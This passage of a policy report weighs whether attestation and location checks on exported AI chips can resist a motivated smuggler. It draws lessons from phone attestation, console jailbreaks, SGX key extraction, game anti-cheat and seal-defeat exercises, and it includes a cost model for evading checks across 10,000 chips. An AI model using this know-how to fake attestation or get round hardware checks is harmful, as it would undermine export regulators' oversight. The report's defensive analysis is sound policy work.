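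Each H100 already has its own key, so revoking one would affect only that chip. A regulator could also record each chip's key at the time of sale. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends something similar for phones, where an app stores a particular phone's key instead of trusting every key that Google vouches for. A key leaked from another device is then useless. Recording keys would not help if the chip's buyer extracted its key.

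### Honest phones that fail and old phones that pass

GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused version of Android that runs mainly on Google's Pixel phones. Its users cannot make contactless payments with Google Wallet, because Google accepts only certified systems. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that phones with Android 12 or older can still earn the strong grade without recent security updates. A phone unpatched for years may therefore pass while an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone fails.

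Banks have made similar choices. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) describes an X thread in which the GrapheneOS project said that some of its users were again having trouble logging in to the banking app Revolut. The app still supports Android 9, which was released in 2018. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects user reports that the bank's app opens normally on uncertified systems but sometimes blocks payments.

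The phone's hardware can identify GrapheneOS correctly through key attestation, and the GrapheneOS developers publish the values a bank would need to accept it. They also say that some certified phones shipped with broken attestation and that Play Integrity passes them anyway. GrapheneOS has an obvious interest in the dispute, but its complaint shows how much a device's result depends on the list of approved software and on whoever maintains it. For AI chips, the manufacturer would probably maintain that list. A data centre could fail the check because of a modified driver, even if no chips had been smuggled, so a regulator would need its own way to hear appeals.

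Many old phones cannot get updates, so exempting them avoids penalizing owners who have done nothing wrong, but it also gives cheats a reason to use an old phone. The choice of whether to exempt old hardware also arises with exported AI chips, because the H100s already abroad may never meet a standard written for newer chips.

### Changing the cryptography

Google is also replacing the root certificate at the top of the chain. Phones with remote provisioning began moving to a new root in February 2026 and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Phones with factory keys cannot switch, so every verifier must keep trusting the old root as well.

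Events in December 2026 have made such changes more urgent. US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The next day, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certain website certificates that rely on P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*). *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) notes that phone security chips also rely on the same cryptography, and repeats Schneier's second-hand report that P-256 is broken.

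If that report is right, revoking individual keys would not be enough, because an attacker might be able to calculate a P-256 attestation key from its public certificate without touching the phone. This would be a class break, an attack that works on every device of a type. According to *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn't playing around with security* (Simons, 2026), the Pixel 11 has hardware support for checking its start-up software with a post-quantum signature. Keys and algorithms fixed in older hardware are much harder to replace, which is a reason to make them replaceable in any AI chip that a regulator expects to check for a decade.

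### A bank's phones and a smuggler's chips

Phones show that companies can enrol billions of devices in attestation, tighten the rules for most of them within months, and revoke keys that many people abuse. There are far fewer AI chips, so scale alone should not prevent a regulator from doing the same. Getting data centres to install updates may be harder, since phone owners usually want their apps to keep working and so have a reason to update.

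Experience with phones provides much less evidence about how well attestation works against a rich and patient cheat. Suppose a bank has ten million customers, its checks miss 1,000 fraudulent phones, and each costs it $500. The bank loses $500,000, which it can weigh against the cost of turning honest customers away. It also has spending limits and fraud monitoring to catch fraud that attestation misses.

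Suppose an export authority oversees a million chips and one buyer diverts 3,000 of them. The check may still be correct for 99.7% of the chips, but the authority cares about the other 3,000. At the Action Fund's prices for smuggled chips, those are worth $108 million to $150 million. Spending $10 million to defeat the check would add only about $3,300 to the buyer's cost per chip, but someone who wants to modify a single phone could never justify spending that much.

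This buyer also fits A-SIT Plus' description of who gains most from stolen keys, someone who controls the device and can carefully manage how often a key is used. Google catches many leaks because a leaked key turns up on too many phones. A smuggler who extracts a chip's key needs to use it for only that one chip, so the leak would not be caught this way.

Revoking a key would also hurt a chip smuggler less than a phone's owner. The owner may lose access to a banking app, but a smuggled chip keeps computing after it fails a check.

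## Attestation in game consoles, film playback and anti-cheat software

Phone owners usually want their phones to pass the checks, but many game console owners want to get past their console's checks, because a console that runs unapproved software can also run copied games. They have the device at home for as long as they like, so they are in much the same position as someone holding a smuggled AI chip. Console makers have worked on this problem for decades. One of the three consoles below lasted 13 months before someone publicly broke its protection, and another lasted 12 years.

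### Three consoles

A console is meant to run only software its maker has signed. Code burned into the processor checks the first layer of software, which then checks the next, much like the chain of measurements on an H100. But a console refuses to run a layer that fails the check, whereas attestation only reports the failure.

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed that outsiders could calculate Sony's private signing key because Sony had made its signatures carelessly. Anyone could then sign software that every existing PlayStation 3 would accept. Sony changed its keys in a later update, but owners of modified consoles could decline to install it. Sony also banned modified consoles from its online network. A banned console could still play copied games offline, and some owners got back online by copying the identity of an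 unbanned console.

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of its Nvidia processor. Nintendo had sold about 18 million consoles by then, and no update could repair them because the code could not be changed. Nintendo began shipping corrected consoles within months. Each Switch has its own certificate, so Nintendo could also block individual consoles from its online services. Their owners lost online play and the download shop but kept everything that worked offline.

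Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in November 2013, to withstand physical attack by its owner. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes layers of software with separate protection and keys that change between versions, so breaking one version does not let anyone run later games. The only exception was the start-up code in the silicon. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, said on Microsoft's behalf that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy, but that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had resisted this for close to six years. This overstated the PlayStation 4's security, since hackers were already running copied games on some consoles with old firmware.

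In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the Xbox One's start-up code. TechSpot calls the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, and Pure Xbox (2026) reports that a software update cannot fix the flaw. However, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires difficult hardware changes to each console.

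| Console | Time until the public break | Class break? | What online bans could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | About 4 years | Yes, for all consoles then sold | Remove online play, though some owners evaded the ban |
| Nintendo Switch | 13 months | Yes, until Nintendo changed the chip | Remove online play and downloads |
| Xbox One | Just over 12 years | Yes, for the 2013 model, but with work on each console | Remove online play, if Microsoft can recognise the console |

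How long a console goes unbroken depends on people's motives as well as on its engineering. For its first few years, the PlayStation 3 let owners install Linux, so hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs had no need to break it. Sony removed the option in April 2010, eight months before fail0verflow's talk. Microsoft similarly let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a special mode from 2016. Nobody knows how long the Xbox One would have lasted if more people had badly wanted to break it.

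Still, 12 years of protection is impressive for a device that cost $499 at launch, and an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars leaves far more money for security. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One more than five years before Gaasedelen's talk. If an AI chip's protection also lasted 12 years, the chip would probably be obsolete by the time anyone broke it.

Newer consoles may not do as well. The Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, and Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, reports that someone has used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to help jailbreak it (remove the maker's restrictions), although limits remain. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, describes a run of PlayStation jailbreaks the same month that AI may also have helped with. If AI has made jailbreaking easier, a similar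 design would not last as long now as the records of older consoles suggest.

### Ultra-high-definition films on a PC

Film studios have the same problem with people who own both the disc and the player. According to CCC, a German hacker association, the group that runs Blu-ray's copy protection revoked keys that hackers had extracted from player software, but hackers kept extracting new ones. The group was stricter with ultra-high-definition discs, which people could play on a PC only with a program called PowerDVD and an Intel processor with SGX, the older enclave design that WireTap later broke. The decryption ran inside the enclave, where the PC's owner was not meant to see the keys.

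*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD in 2022 on an Intel laptop processor without security updates. They extracted the processor's attestation keys using a weakness that other researchers had published in 2018. They could then run PowerDVD's enclave code outside any enclave and sign reports falsely attesting that it was running inside one. The service that distributes disc keys could not distinguish these reports from genuine ones and sent the researchers the disc keys.

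Attestation had partly worked, because Intel's reports showed that the machine was out of date. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, accepted such machines anyway. Fixes for SGX came as firmware updates, which most people never install, so requiring them would have stopped paying customers from watching their discs. PC makers took almost two months on average to release fixes for six major SGX weaknesses, and some products never got one. The researchers expected CyberLink to go on trusting unpatched machines.

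Intel has since removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation, and confirms that PCs with the newer processors cannot play the discs. The older PCs that still have SGX have known weaknesses. Discs last for decades, but the scheme depended on a part that Intel could drop after a few years. A rule for AI chips that relies on one maker's enclave could likewise become unworkable on new chips if the maker drops the enclave.

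SGX.Fail's other example shows that revocation can be slow even after a flaw becomes public. In August 2022, researchers published an attack on SGX, along with working code. Intel planned to wait seven months before making unpatched machines fail attestation, to give owners time to update, but later moved the date up to November. Meanwhile, a blockchain called Secret Network kept admitting vulnerable machines until the SGX.Fail researchers warned its developers. Anyone who joined with such a machine could extract the network's master key and decrypt all its past private transactions.

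### Why games check how a PC starts

Cheats in online shooters are usually programs that show a player where opponents are hiding or aim the player's weapon. They run on the player's own PC, and so does the anti-cheat software meant to catch them. Whichever has more control over the machine has the advantage, so most leading anti-cheat systems run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Riot Games' Vanguard, which protects the shooter *Valorant*, goes further and loads when the PC starts, so that a cheat can't load first and hide.

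But something could still tamper with the PC before Vanguard loads. Since 2021, Riot has therefore required *Valorant* players on Windows 11 to have a trusted platform module (a security chip) and Secure Boot, a setting that lets a PC start only with approved, signed software. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, both released in late 2025, have similar requirements. Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) reports that Vanguard can now load only when needed on PCs that pass six security checks.

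A player's PC could also misreport its settings. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that *Call of Duty* would therefore use remote attestation, with Microsoft's servers checking the evidence. Activision explains that since mid-2026, players whose PCs fail the check have been limited to a few game modes and can't play with those whose PCs pass. Some PCs fail because of faulty firmware that only the manufacturer can fix. Techopedia reports claims that cheats could bypass the new protections, and Activision's reply that Microsoft had already fixed the weakness.

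These rules rely on Secure Boot, but Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that even novices could have bypassed it for 13 of its 14 years, because Microsoft had left its signature valid on 11 start-up components known to be defective. A PC that used one of them could still have shown Secure Boot as on.

### Cheating before and after the checks

EA, the publisher of *Battlefield 6*, releases unusually detailed figures on cheating in the game. It estimates the share of matches affected by at least one cheater, including suspected cheaters it can't prove were cheating. The share of players who cheat is much smaller, because dozens of people can play in one match.

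EA_Leeuw, a community manager at EA, reported in a post that the share of clean matches in *Battlefield 6* rose from 93.1% to nearly 98% during the public trial before launch, while the share of players with Secure Boot rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. EA was also tuning its detection during those days, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much Secure Boot contributed.

| Date | Matches affected | Circumstances |
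|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 2% | First week after launch |
| 19 April 2026 | 4.95% | Peak for the month |
| 11 May | 5.61% | Day before EA switched on new checks |
| 19 May | 3.14% | One week after the new checks |
| End of May | 5.09% | Cheats fake a compliant security chip |
| End of June | 6.59% | EA warns players of stricter rules |
| 25 August | 2.89% | New definition of an affected match |
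| September | 3.27% to 3.64% | Strict rules in force |

The new checks in May cut the rate by 44% in a week, even though a new ranked mode was attracting more cheats. Within another 12 days, the rate had risen again, reversing about four-fifths of that drop. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) explains that cheat makers had begun faking the security chip. EA knew about the method but had tolerated it, because blocking it would also have made honest players with faulty chips on their motherboards fail the checks.

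The exemption covered about 1.24% of active accounts, and EA says most of them were using it to cheat. This may be the most useful result for chip governance, because a regulator would also have to exempt some honest owners whose hardware fails the check. In a fleet of a million chips, an exemption of the same size would cover 12,400 chips, more than enough to conceal smuggled ones.

EA closed the gap on 28 August, 101 days after the low point in May, when it began strict enforcement. It had waited for manufacturers to fix their firmware and for players to install the fixes. The figures show no clear further drop from this step. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) dates the lowest rate to three days before strict enforcement, and *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) puts the rate at 3.41% at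 the end of September. The rule may have prevented a rise, but the figures don't establish that.

EA changed the measure's definition in August after finding that players were reporting skilled opponents as cheats, which had inflated the rate. The June and September figures are therefore not directly comparable. EA is also evaluating its own system, as is Activision, which says that nearly 99% of games in the *Black Ops 7* trial were free of cheats.

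### Anti-cheat strength and the price of cheats

In *Anti-Cheat*, an independent study, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the defences of 11 popular shooters. They ran 14 experiments on each game, such as altering its files or loading unapproved code into the kernel, and recorded whether the anti-cheat software blocked the attempt or banned the account. *Valorant* came first and *Fortnite* second. *Battlefield 1*, which had almost no defences on the player's PC, came last.

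They then found cheats on sale for all 11 games, mostly by monthly subscription, for about $10 to $240. Games with stronger defences tended to have cheats that were more expensive (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is perfect) and worked less of the time. Over 37 days, the average cheat for *Valorant* worked 50% of the time, compared with 98% for *Battlefield 1*. A game's popularity had almost no relation to the price of its cheats.

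The exact correlation means little because it covers only 11 games, and the researchers chose the experiments that defined strength. But the pattern is plausible. It supports the argument that a check can be worth having even if people can evade it, since doubling a cheat's price and making it fail half the time would put off many teenagers.

The 80 cheat-selling sites in the study had an estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and took in an estimated $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The team's 2025 slides for Black Hat, a security conference, give only the higher customer figure. A commercial cheat has to work on thousands of ordinary PCs whose owners will not rebuild their operating system or solder anything. Collins and colleagues note that this restricts cheat makers to weaker attacks than a PC's owner could in principle carry out.

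### Hardware cheats

Some players go further and add a device that reads the game's memory and passes it to a second computer, so the first PC runs no cheat software for the anti-cheat system to find. Others use adapters that alter the signals from a controller, for instance to steady a weapon. Collins and colleagues left out hardware cheats, so the prices and failure rates they report don't cover these methods.

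PCs have a protection that limits which parts of memory an added device can read. But in December 2025, Riot reported that some motherboards from four large manufacturers showed this protection as active during start-up before it was working. An attestation report that recorded the setting would have correctly shown it as active while the memory was still unprotected. Riot asked affected players to update their firmware.

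Activision relies on detecting controller adapters by looking for play that a human couldn't produce. It says nearly two-thirds of players who were temporarily banned for using an adapter came back without it. The bans worked on these players because they wanted to keep playing, and some had thought adapters were allowed, since ordinary shops sell them.

### Comparing consoles with AI chips

Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor complain in *SoK* that research on tampering with circuit boards often cites console modifications as a motive but rarely discusses the design or the errors that made them possible. Those details matter here too, since Sony's mistake with its signing key is weak evidence about Nvidia's keys. It is more useful to compare the conditions under which people attack and defend these devices, which differ in several ways.

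There are far fewer AI chips than game consoles, so a regulator could keep a register of them and inspect some. Sony sold more than 87 million PlayStation 3s, mostly to households it could not identify. However, a popular console also attracts thousands of hobbyists who publish what they find, which is how Nintendo learned that it needed a new chip. Few people outside large companies can take an H100 apart, and a smuggler who breaks one has strong reason to keep it secret. A long period without a public break would therefore be weaker evidence that an AI chip is secure than it was for the Xbox One.

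Evading the protection on a single AI chip is worth far more than evading it on a console. A presentation on the first Xbox at CHES (2002), a conference on cryptographic hardware, used a figure of $1,000 for the games bought over a console's lifetime. At the Action Fund's prices, a smuggled chip is worth 36 to 50 times as much. If defeating the protection took $1,000 of skilled work per device, a console owner would gain nothing, but the work would add less than 3% to the cost of a $36,000 chip. Microsoft can regard the 2026 attack as tolerable because it takes so much work per console, but the same attack on an AI chip would be a serious failure.

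The comparison with AI chips holds best when the attacker physically possesses the hardware. Microsoft planned for this in its consoles from the start, whereas Nvidia's threat model for the H100 covers only some physical attacks. TEE.fail resembles the hardware cheats used in games, since both bypass the software by reading memory from outside.

Console makers have an advantage over chip regulators because online games need a network connection. A banned player loses access to those games, which for *Battlefield 6* means most of the product. A banned AI chip would still do everything its owner needs, much like a PlayStation 3 playing copied games offline. This would change if chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working, as they would under the stricter bill that Representative Foster has planned. The Chip Security Act does not require such a licence.

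The same advantage lets console makers require the latest software before a player goes online or starts a new game, and the Xbox One's changing keys made this especially effective. A data centre can usually run new AI models on old firmware, so a smuggler could refuse every update. Updates also couldn't have fixed the flaws in the Switch's or the Xbox One's start-up code, and AI chips have code of this kind too.

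Console makers also have a stronger financial incentive than Nvidia to prevent misuse of their hardware. They have often sold consoles at little or no profit and earned their money from games, so piracy cost them directly. Nvidia has already been paid for a chip by the time someone smuggles it, so a regulator would probably have to keep political pressure on it through inspections and fines. Even EA, which loses players when cheats spoil matches, left a known gap open for months to avoid annoying honest customers.

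Finally, a state has resources that no console hacker or cheat seller has. The 80 cheat sites' combined yearly revenue was less than 2% of the Action Fund's estimate of the value of AI chips smuggled in 2024. A government could pay for a laboratory, buy hundreds of chips to destroy in tests, and order local companies to help. If hobbyists broke an AI chip's protection, it would be safe to assume a state could too, but their failure would be weak evidence that a state would also fail.

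## Why one success and one failure do not weigh the same

Regulators can learn more from hobbyists who break an AI chip's protection than from hobbyists who fail, partly because a single break disproves the claim that no adversary can defeat the protection. Failed attacks can't prove that claim, however many there are, because it covers every adversary and every method. The claim that a mechanism can work requires only that it work under at least one set of conditions, so one success proves it and no number of failures can disprove it.

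Claims that a mechanism is ready are usually about rates and costs. Someone who calls location checks ready presumably means that the checks give the right answer often enough to be useful across the chips a rule covers, and that defeating them would cost more than smugglers would pay. One success hardly supports such a claim, and one break doesn't necessarily refute it.

### The argument in steps

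The case for giving a break more weight than a success goes roughly like this:

1. A governance mechanism has to work against a party that wants it to fail.
2. That party chooses the conditions, including the chip, the site, the network route and the method.
3. Security therefore depends on the worst case that the adversary can reach, not on the average case.
4. A trial in which everyone cooperates includes none of the adversary's choices, so it gives almost no evidence about the worst case.
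5. A break reveals one bad case and puts an upper limit on the cost of defeating the mechanism.
6. A break should therefore change an estimate of the mechanism's security more than a success does.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because adversaries don't always find the worst case. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that attackers may leave a weakness unused because they haven't found it or because they have an easier way in. A smuggler who can bribe a warehouse manager doesn't need to lease a private fibre line. A badly flawed mechanism can work well for years, but only while attackers haven't found the flaw or have an easier way around the mechanism.

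Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a location check would resist smugglers. Weak checks also tend to work when nobody attacks them, so a friendly demonstration would succeed 90% of the time with a weak check and 95% of the time with a resistant one. A successful demonstration should therefore raise the regulator's estimate only to about 51%. Now suppose that a skilled team instead tries to defeat the check, and would succeed half the time against a weak one and never against a resistant one. The estimate should rise to 67% if the team fails and fall to zero if it succeeds.

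### Why more successful trials add little

Doctors have a standard rule for estimating the risk of something that hasn't happened yet. As Eypasch (1995) explains in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. The reasoning is short. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

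(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, 3,000 location checks without an error would put the error rate below 0.1%.

However, *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, and an adversary doesn't choose cases at random. Suppose one in 10,000 combinations of site and network route lets a diverted chip pass the check. A test of 3,000 random combinations has a 26% chance of including a bad one, so the testers would probably report no failures. They would be right that the average error rate is below 0.1%, but a smuggler who finds a bad combination can use it for every chip, and the check would miss them all.

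Many of the tests so far are also much smaller than this. Alpay and Alpay's method rejected all 11 false locations claimed for a B200. Even if those locations had been chosen at random from the places a cheat might claim, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 24%.

Random trials are more useful when the verifier controls the randomness. Ge and colleagues' enclave secretly picks which training steps to check, so their calculated detection rate for a given number of forged steps also holds against someone trying to cheat, provided the enclave is secure.

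*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. The equivalent for a governance prototype is to ask who tried to defeat it and with what resources. For most of the prototypes here, nobody is known to have tried.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

Herley argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a secure system must also withstand future attacks. He mentions using a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't prove the password is safe, but nobody can refute a critic who says someone will eventually guess it.

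One successful attack refutes a claim that a security measure is sufficient. Refuting a claim that a measure is necessary would require finding a system that is secure without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, so the claim can't be tested. Herley concludes that security requirements tend to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a countermeasure but no observation can justify removing one.

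This is a problem for both sides of the debate over AI chips. Advocates who call location verification "proven" without naming an adversary leave it unclear what would count as failure. Opponents who say that determined smugglers will get around it give no date or budget, so nothing could prove them wrong. Herley cites "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition so vague that nobody can show it has been met. Opponents could also keep asking for seals, cameras and new silicon, and no evidence could show that any of these was unnecessary.

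His remedy is to state what would make a claim false. An advocate of location checks might say that a team of five with $1 million, 20 chips and a year cannot make a chip in Shenzhen pass as one in Kuala Lumpur. If the team succeeds, the claim is false, but if it fails, the claim has passed one serious test and a different team might still succeed.

A mathematical proof of security doesn't avoid the problem, because it applies only to a model of the system. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) describes an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to computers remotely. Researchers had proved a variant of SSH secure, but their model ignored differences in how real software reports errors, and attackers could use these to extract small amounts of information. A proof is still valuable because it limits the doubt to its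 assumptions. For attestation, the doubtful assumption is usually that the machine's owner can't get the key.

It is hard to get researchers to state such assumptions. Herley and van Oorschot cite a workshop whose organisers spent three years asking authors for explicit hypotheses, with almost no effect. The organisers found that enforcing the rule would have left them without papers.

### A break is also a demonstration

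A published attack, like a prototype, is usually the work of skilled people in a laboratory, on equipment they chose. If it works, it proves that someone can defeat the mechanism, but it may not show how many others could, how long each device would take to defeat, or whether the maker can repair the flaw. Some published attacks turn out not to work at all, including one of the two methods in the first attack on proof-of-learning.

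Herley and van Oorschot complain that attack papers often don't say which belief the attack refutes. Breaking a system that everyone already considered weak adds little. The most useful attacks overturn a shared assumption. For example, engineers commonly assumed that a computer was safe from malicious programs if attackers couldn't insert their own code. A technique called return-oriented programming showed that attackers could instead string together pieces of legitimate code already on it.

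Many breaks can also be fixed. The security specialist Dan Geer writes that implementation mistakes account for the overwhelming majority of vulnerabilities, and a maker can often correct these without changing the design. For chips, the location of the mistake matters more, because some code, such as the start-up code of the Switch and the Xbox One, cannot be fixed.

### Smuggling 10,000 chips

How easily an attack can be repeated also matters. Schneier explains in *Class Breaks* that one clever person can work out how to attack a type of system and then write software that automates the attack. Lawfare's essay on the Heartbleed bug argues that mass exploitation is possible only where many systems share the same flaw. AI chips come in only a few models, so one flaw could affect much of a fleet.

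Suppose a smuggler wants 10,000 chips in a restricted country, each worth $40,000, to pass a location check. One attack is a class break, which uses software to exploit a firmware flaw. The other requires opening each chip to extract its key, which takes eight hours per chip and ruins one in 20. All these figures are assumptions.

| | Class break | Attack on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | $20 million | $1 million |
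| Work and materials per chip | $10 | $1,500 |
| Ruined chips | None | 500, worth $20 million |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $20.1 million | $36 million |
| Average cost per chip | $2,010 | $3,600 |
| Cost per chip if someone else publishes the method | $10 | $3,500 |

Neither total would deter this smuggler, since the attacks add only about 5% and 9% to the cost of each chip. Labour is a bigger obstacle, because opening 10,000 chips takes 80,000 hours of skilled work, or about 40 people for a year. The class break needs a good team only once, and if the method leaks, a smuggler with 20 chips can use it for $200.

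The risk of detection differs even more. If each chip opened carries a 0.1% chance that a supplier, technician or inspector exposes the operation, the smuggler has about a 0.005% chance of finishing all 10,000 undetected, and on average gets through about 1,000 before being exposed. For the class break, if there is a 30% chance that the chip maker learns of the flaw within the year, the smuggler has a 70% chance of keeping all 10,000 chips hidden for that year. If the maker finds out, all the chips could start failing the check at once, but only if the maker can repair the flaw and make the smuggler install the update.

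The comparison is sensitive to these assumptions. If the smuggler uses 100 separate workshops with 100 chips each, and exposing one doesn't lead investigators to the others, about 90 of the workshops will finish. That requires 100 teams with a rare skill, so whether this is feasible depends on how rare the skill is. The time per device also matters. Schneier quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes per machine, compared with the other estimate of 15. An equally fast attack on whatever signs the location reply would be almost as bad for a regulator as a class break.

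### Rewards for building and breaking

A team that builds a prototype can get a publication, a grant or a product to sell, and advocates of a policy have a reason to publicise the prototype. The rewards for breaking a system are more uneven. Researchers can expect attention if they defeat an enclave that many companies rely on, but they have a weaker paper if they defeat a small prototype that nobody uses, because few people believed it was secure.

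Some security researchers also think attack papers get too much emphasis. Herley and van Oorschot report computer scientist Fred Schneider's view that somebody has to find vulnerabilities, but "we should be careful not to portray the activity as research". If reviewers agree, academics have even less reason to spend a year attacking a governance prototype.

A prototype may be unbroken only because nobody has tested it. Outsiders can't usefully attack the H100 location prototype without a published description, and smugglers have a reason to attack a location check in actual use but not a demonstration. Server enclaves have a worse public record than these prototypes partly because they have attracted far more attackers.

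Researchers who try to break a mechanism also have incentives that can make their results misleading. They usually get more credit for showing that an attack is possible than for measuring how long it takes on the thousandth machine, though a regulator may need that measurement more.

### AI and the cost of finding flaws

Looking for flaws became much cheaper in 2026, at least when the code is available. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search open-source roots of trust, including Caliptra, designed for data-centre chips. One agent looks for bugs, another tries to dismiss them, and a third writes a test to reproduce those that remain. A scan cost between $7.62 and $180, depending on the model and the code.

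The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, though some may be repeats from different scans of the same code. In single scans of five other targets, the agents found 27 bugs for about $407, or roughly $15 each, excluding the experts' time. Five of the 27 were in the hardware design of OpenTitan, a security chip used in Chromebooks, and a scan of that design cost about $146.

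These results don't show that anyone can extract a key for $15. Some of the bugs were absent safeguards, which an attacker could exploit only with some other capability, such as physical access. MacDonald and colleagues ran their tests in software and did not attack any chips. Their agents also had the source code, whereas much of the H100's security firmware is closed-source.

The agents also missed many bugs. They found 10 of 34 known bugs with one model and 17 with a stronger one. In five scans of the same firmware with the same model, 16 of the 25 issues found appeared in only one scan. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of security, as is a successful demonstration, for much the same reason.

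A serious mistake can survive for years even where people look for it, as one did in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that the faulty code dates from April 2008. Maintainers had revised it four times, and security auditors and automated tests had missed the error. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), Google's AI found the flaw in May 2026 and Anthropic's found it independently in September. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system with Secure Boot on. To do more than crash the machine, an attacker needs to know the target's firmware build.

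The evidence from ordinary software is broader. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were found several times more often than before. Anthropic, quoted in PC Gamer, said that the run that found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs cost almost $20,000. That is still far less than the $20 million assumed above for a class break, though finding a bug is only part of the work.

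Defenders also have less time to respond. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models could turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. But Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines in use.

Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run because defenders can fix bugs before releasing their code. This seems plausible for future chips, and three root-of-trust projects already use MacDonald and colleagues' agents to check proposed changes. This expectation is less reassuring for chips already abroad, which may never get a fix. There is much less evidence that AI has made physical attacks cheaper, such as probing a chip to extract its key.

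A record of no successful attacks before 2026 is now weaker evidence that a mechanism is secure, because attackers can search old code for flaws again at low cost. But developers of governance mechanisms now have less excuse for not searching their own code first.

### What a break should change in a policy argument

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that people should revise security claims in response to counterexamples, which is how Karl Popper thought scientific theories develop. In a policy argument, they may revise what they say about the adversary or the cost, or they may revise the whole proposal.

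After a successful attack, advocates can sometimes keep a security claim by limiting it to a weaker adversary. After TEE.fail, for example, they can still cite server enclaves as protection against remote hackers, but not against a suspect who owns the machine.

If the relevant adversary can carry out the attack, the next step is to estimate how much work it takes. Eight hours of skilled work per chip might still deter many smugglers, and a check that some people can evade may be worth having. Advocates should then replace "secure" with an estimate of the work needed to evade the check, and officials should reconsider any exports they approved because they expected the check to be stronger.

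The whole proposal should fail if the adversary it targets can easily repeat the attack across the fleet of chips, the maker can't repair the chips already sold, and no other part of the rule would catch the cheating. A permanent flaw that let software fake location replies on every exported chip would defeat a law that relied on signal timing alone. The Chip Security Act could still work despite such a flaw because it also accepts audits, but the Commerce Department would have to stop accepting signal timing as proof for those chips.

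## Exercises that test verification against cheating

Nobody can say how hard a check is to evade until someone has seriously tried. Few AI governance prototypes have undergone such tests, but people who protect cargo and nuclear material have run them for decades.

### Tamper-indicating seals

A tamper-indicating seal shows an inspector whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. To defeat the seal, an attacker has to open the container and reseal it, with the same seal or a copy, without the inspector noticing.

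In the early 1990s, a team under Roger Johnston at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began trying to defeat seals for government agencies and companies. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) reported that the team had defeated all 94 seals it had studied. Johnston later led similar work at Argonne, another US national laboratory, where the count reached 244 seals and 393 successful attacks. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, more than half of these seals were in use for critical purposes. About 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards, which check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

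Argonne's published times for defeating seals are for one well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods. Expensive seals hardly did better than cheap ones, although prices varied by a factor of 10,000. Each extra dollar in price added about 0.3 seconds to the time needed, or about half a minute per $100.

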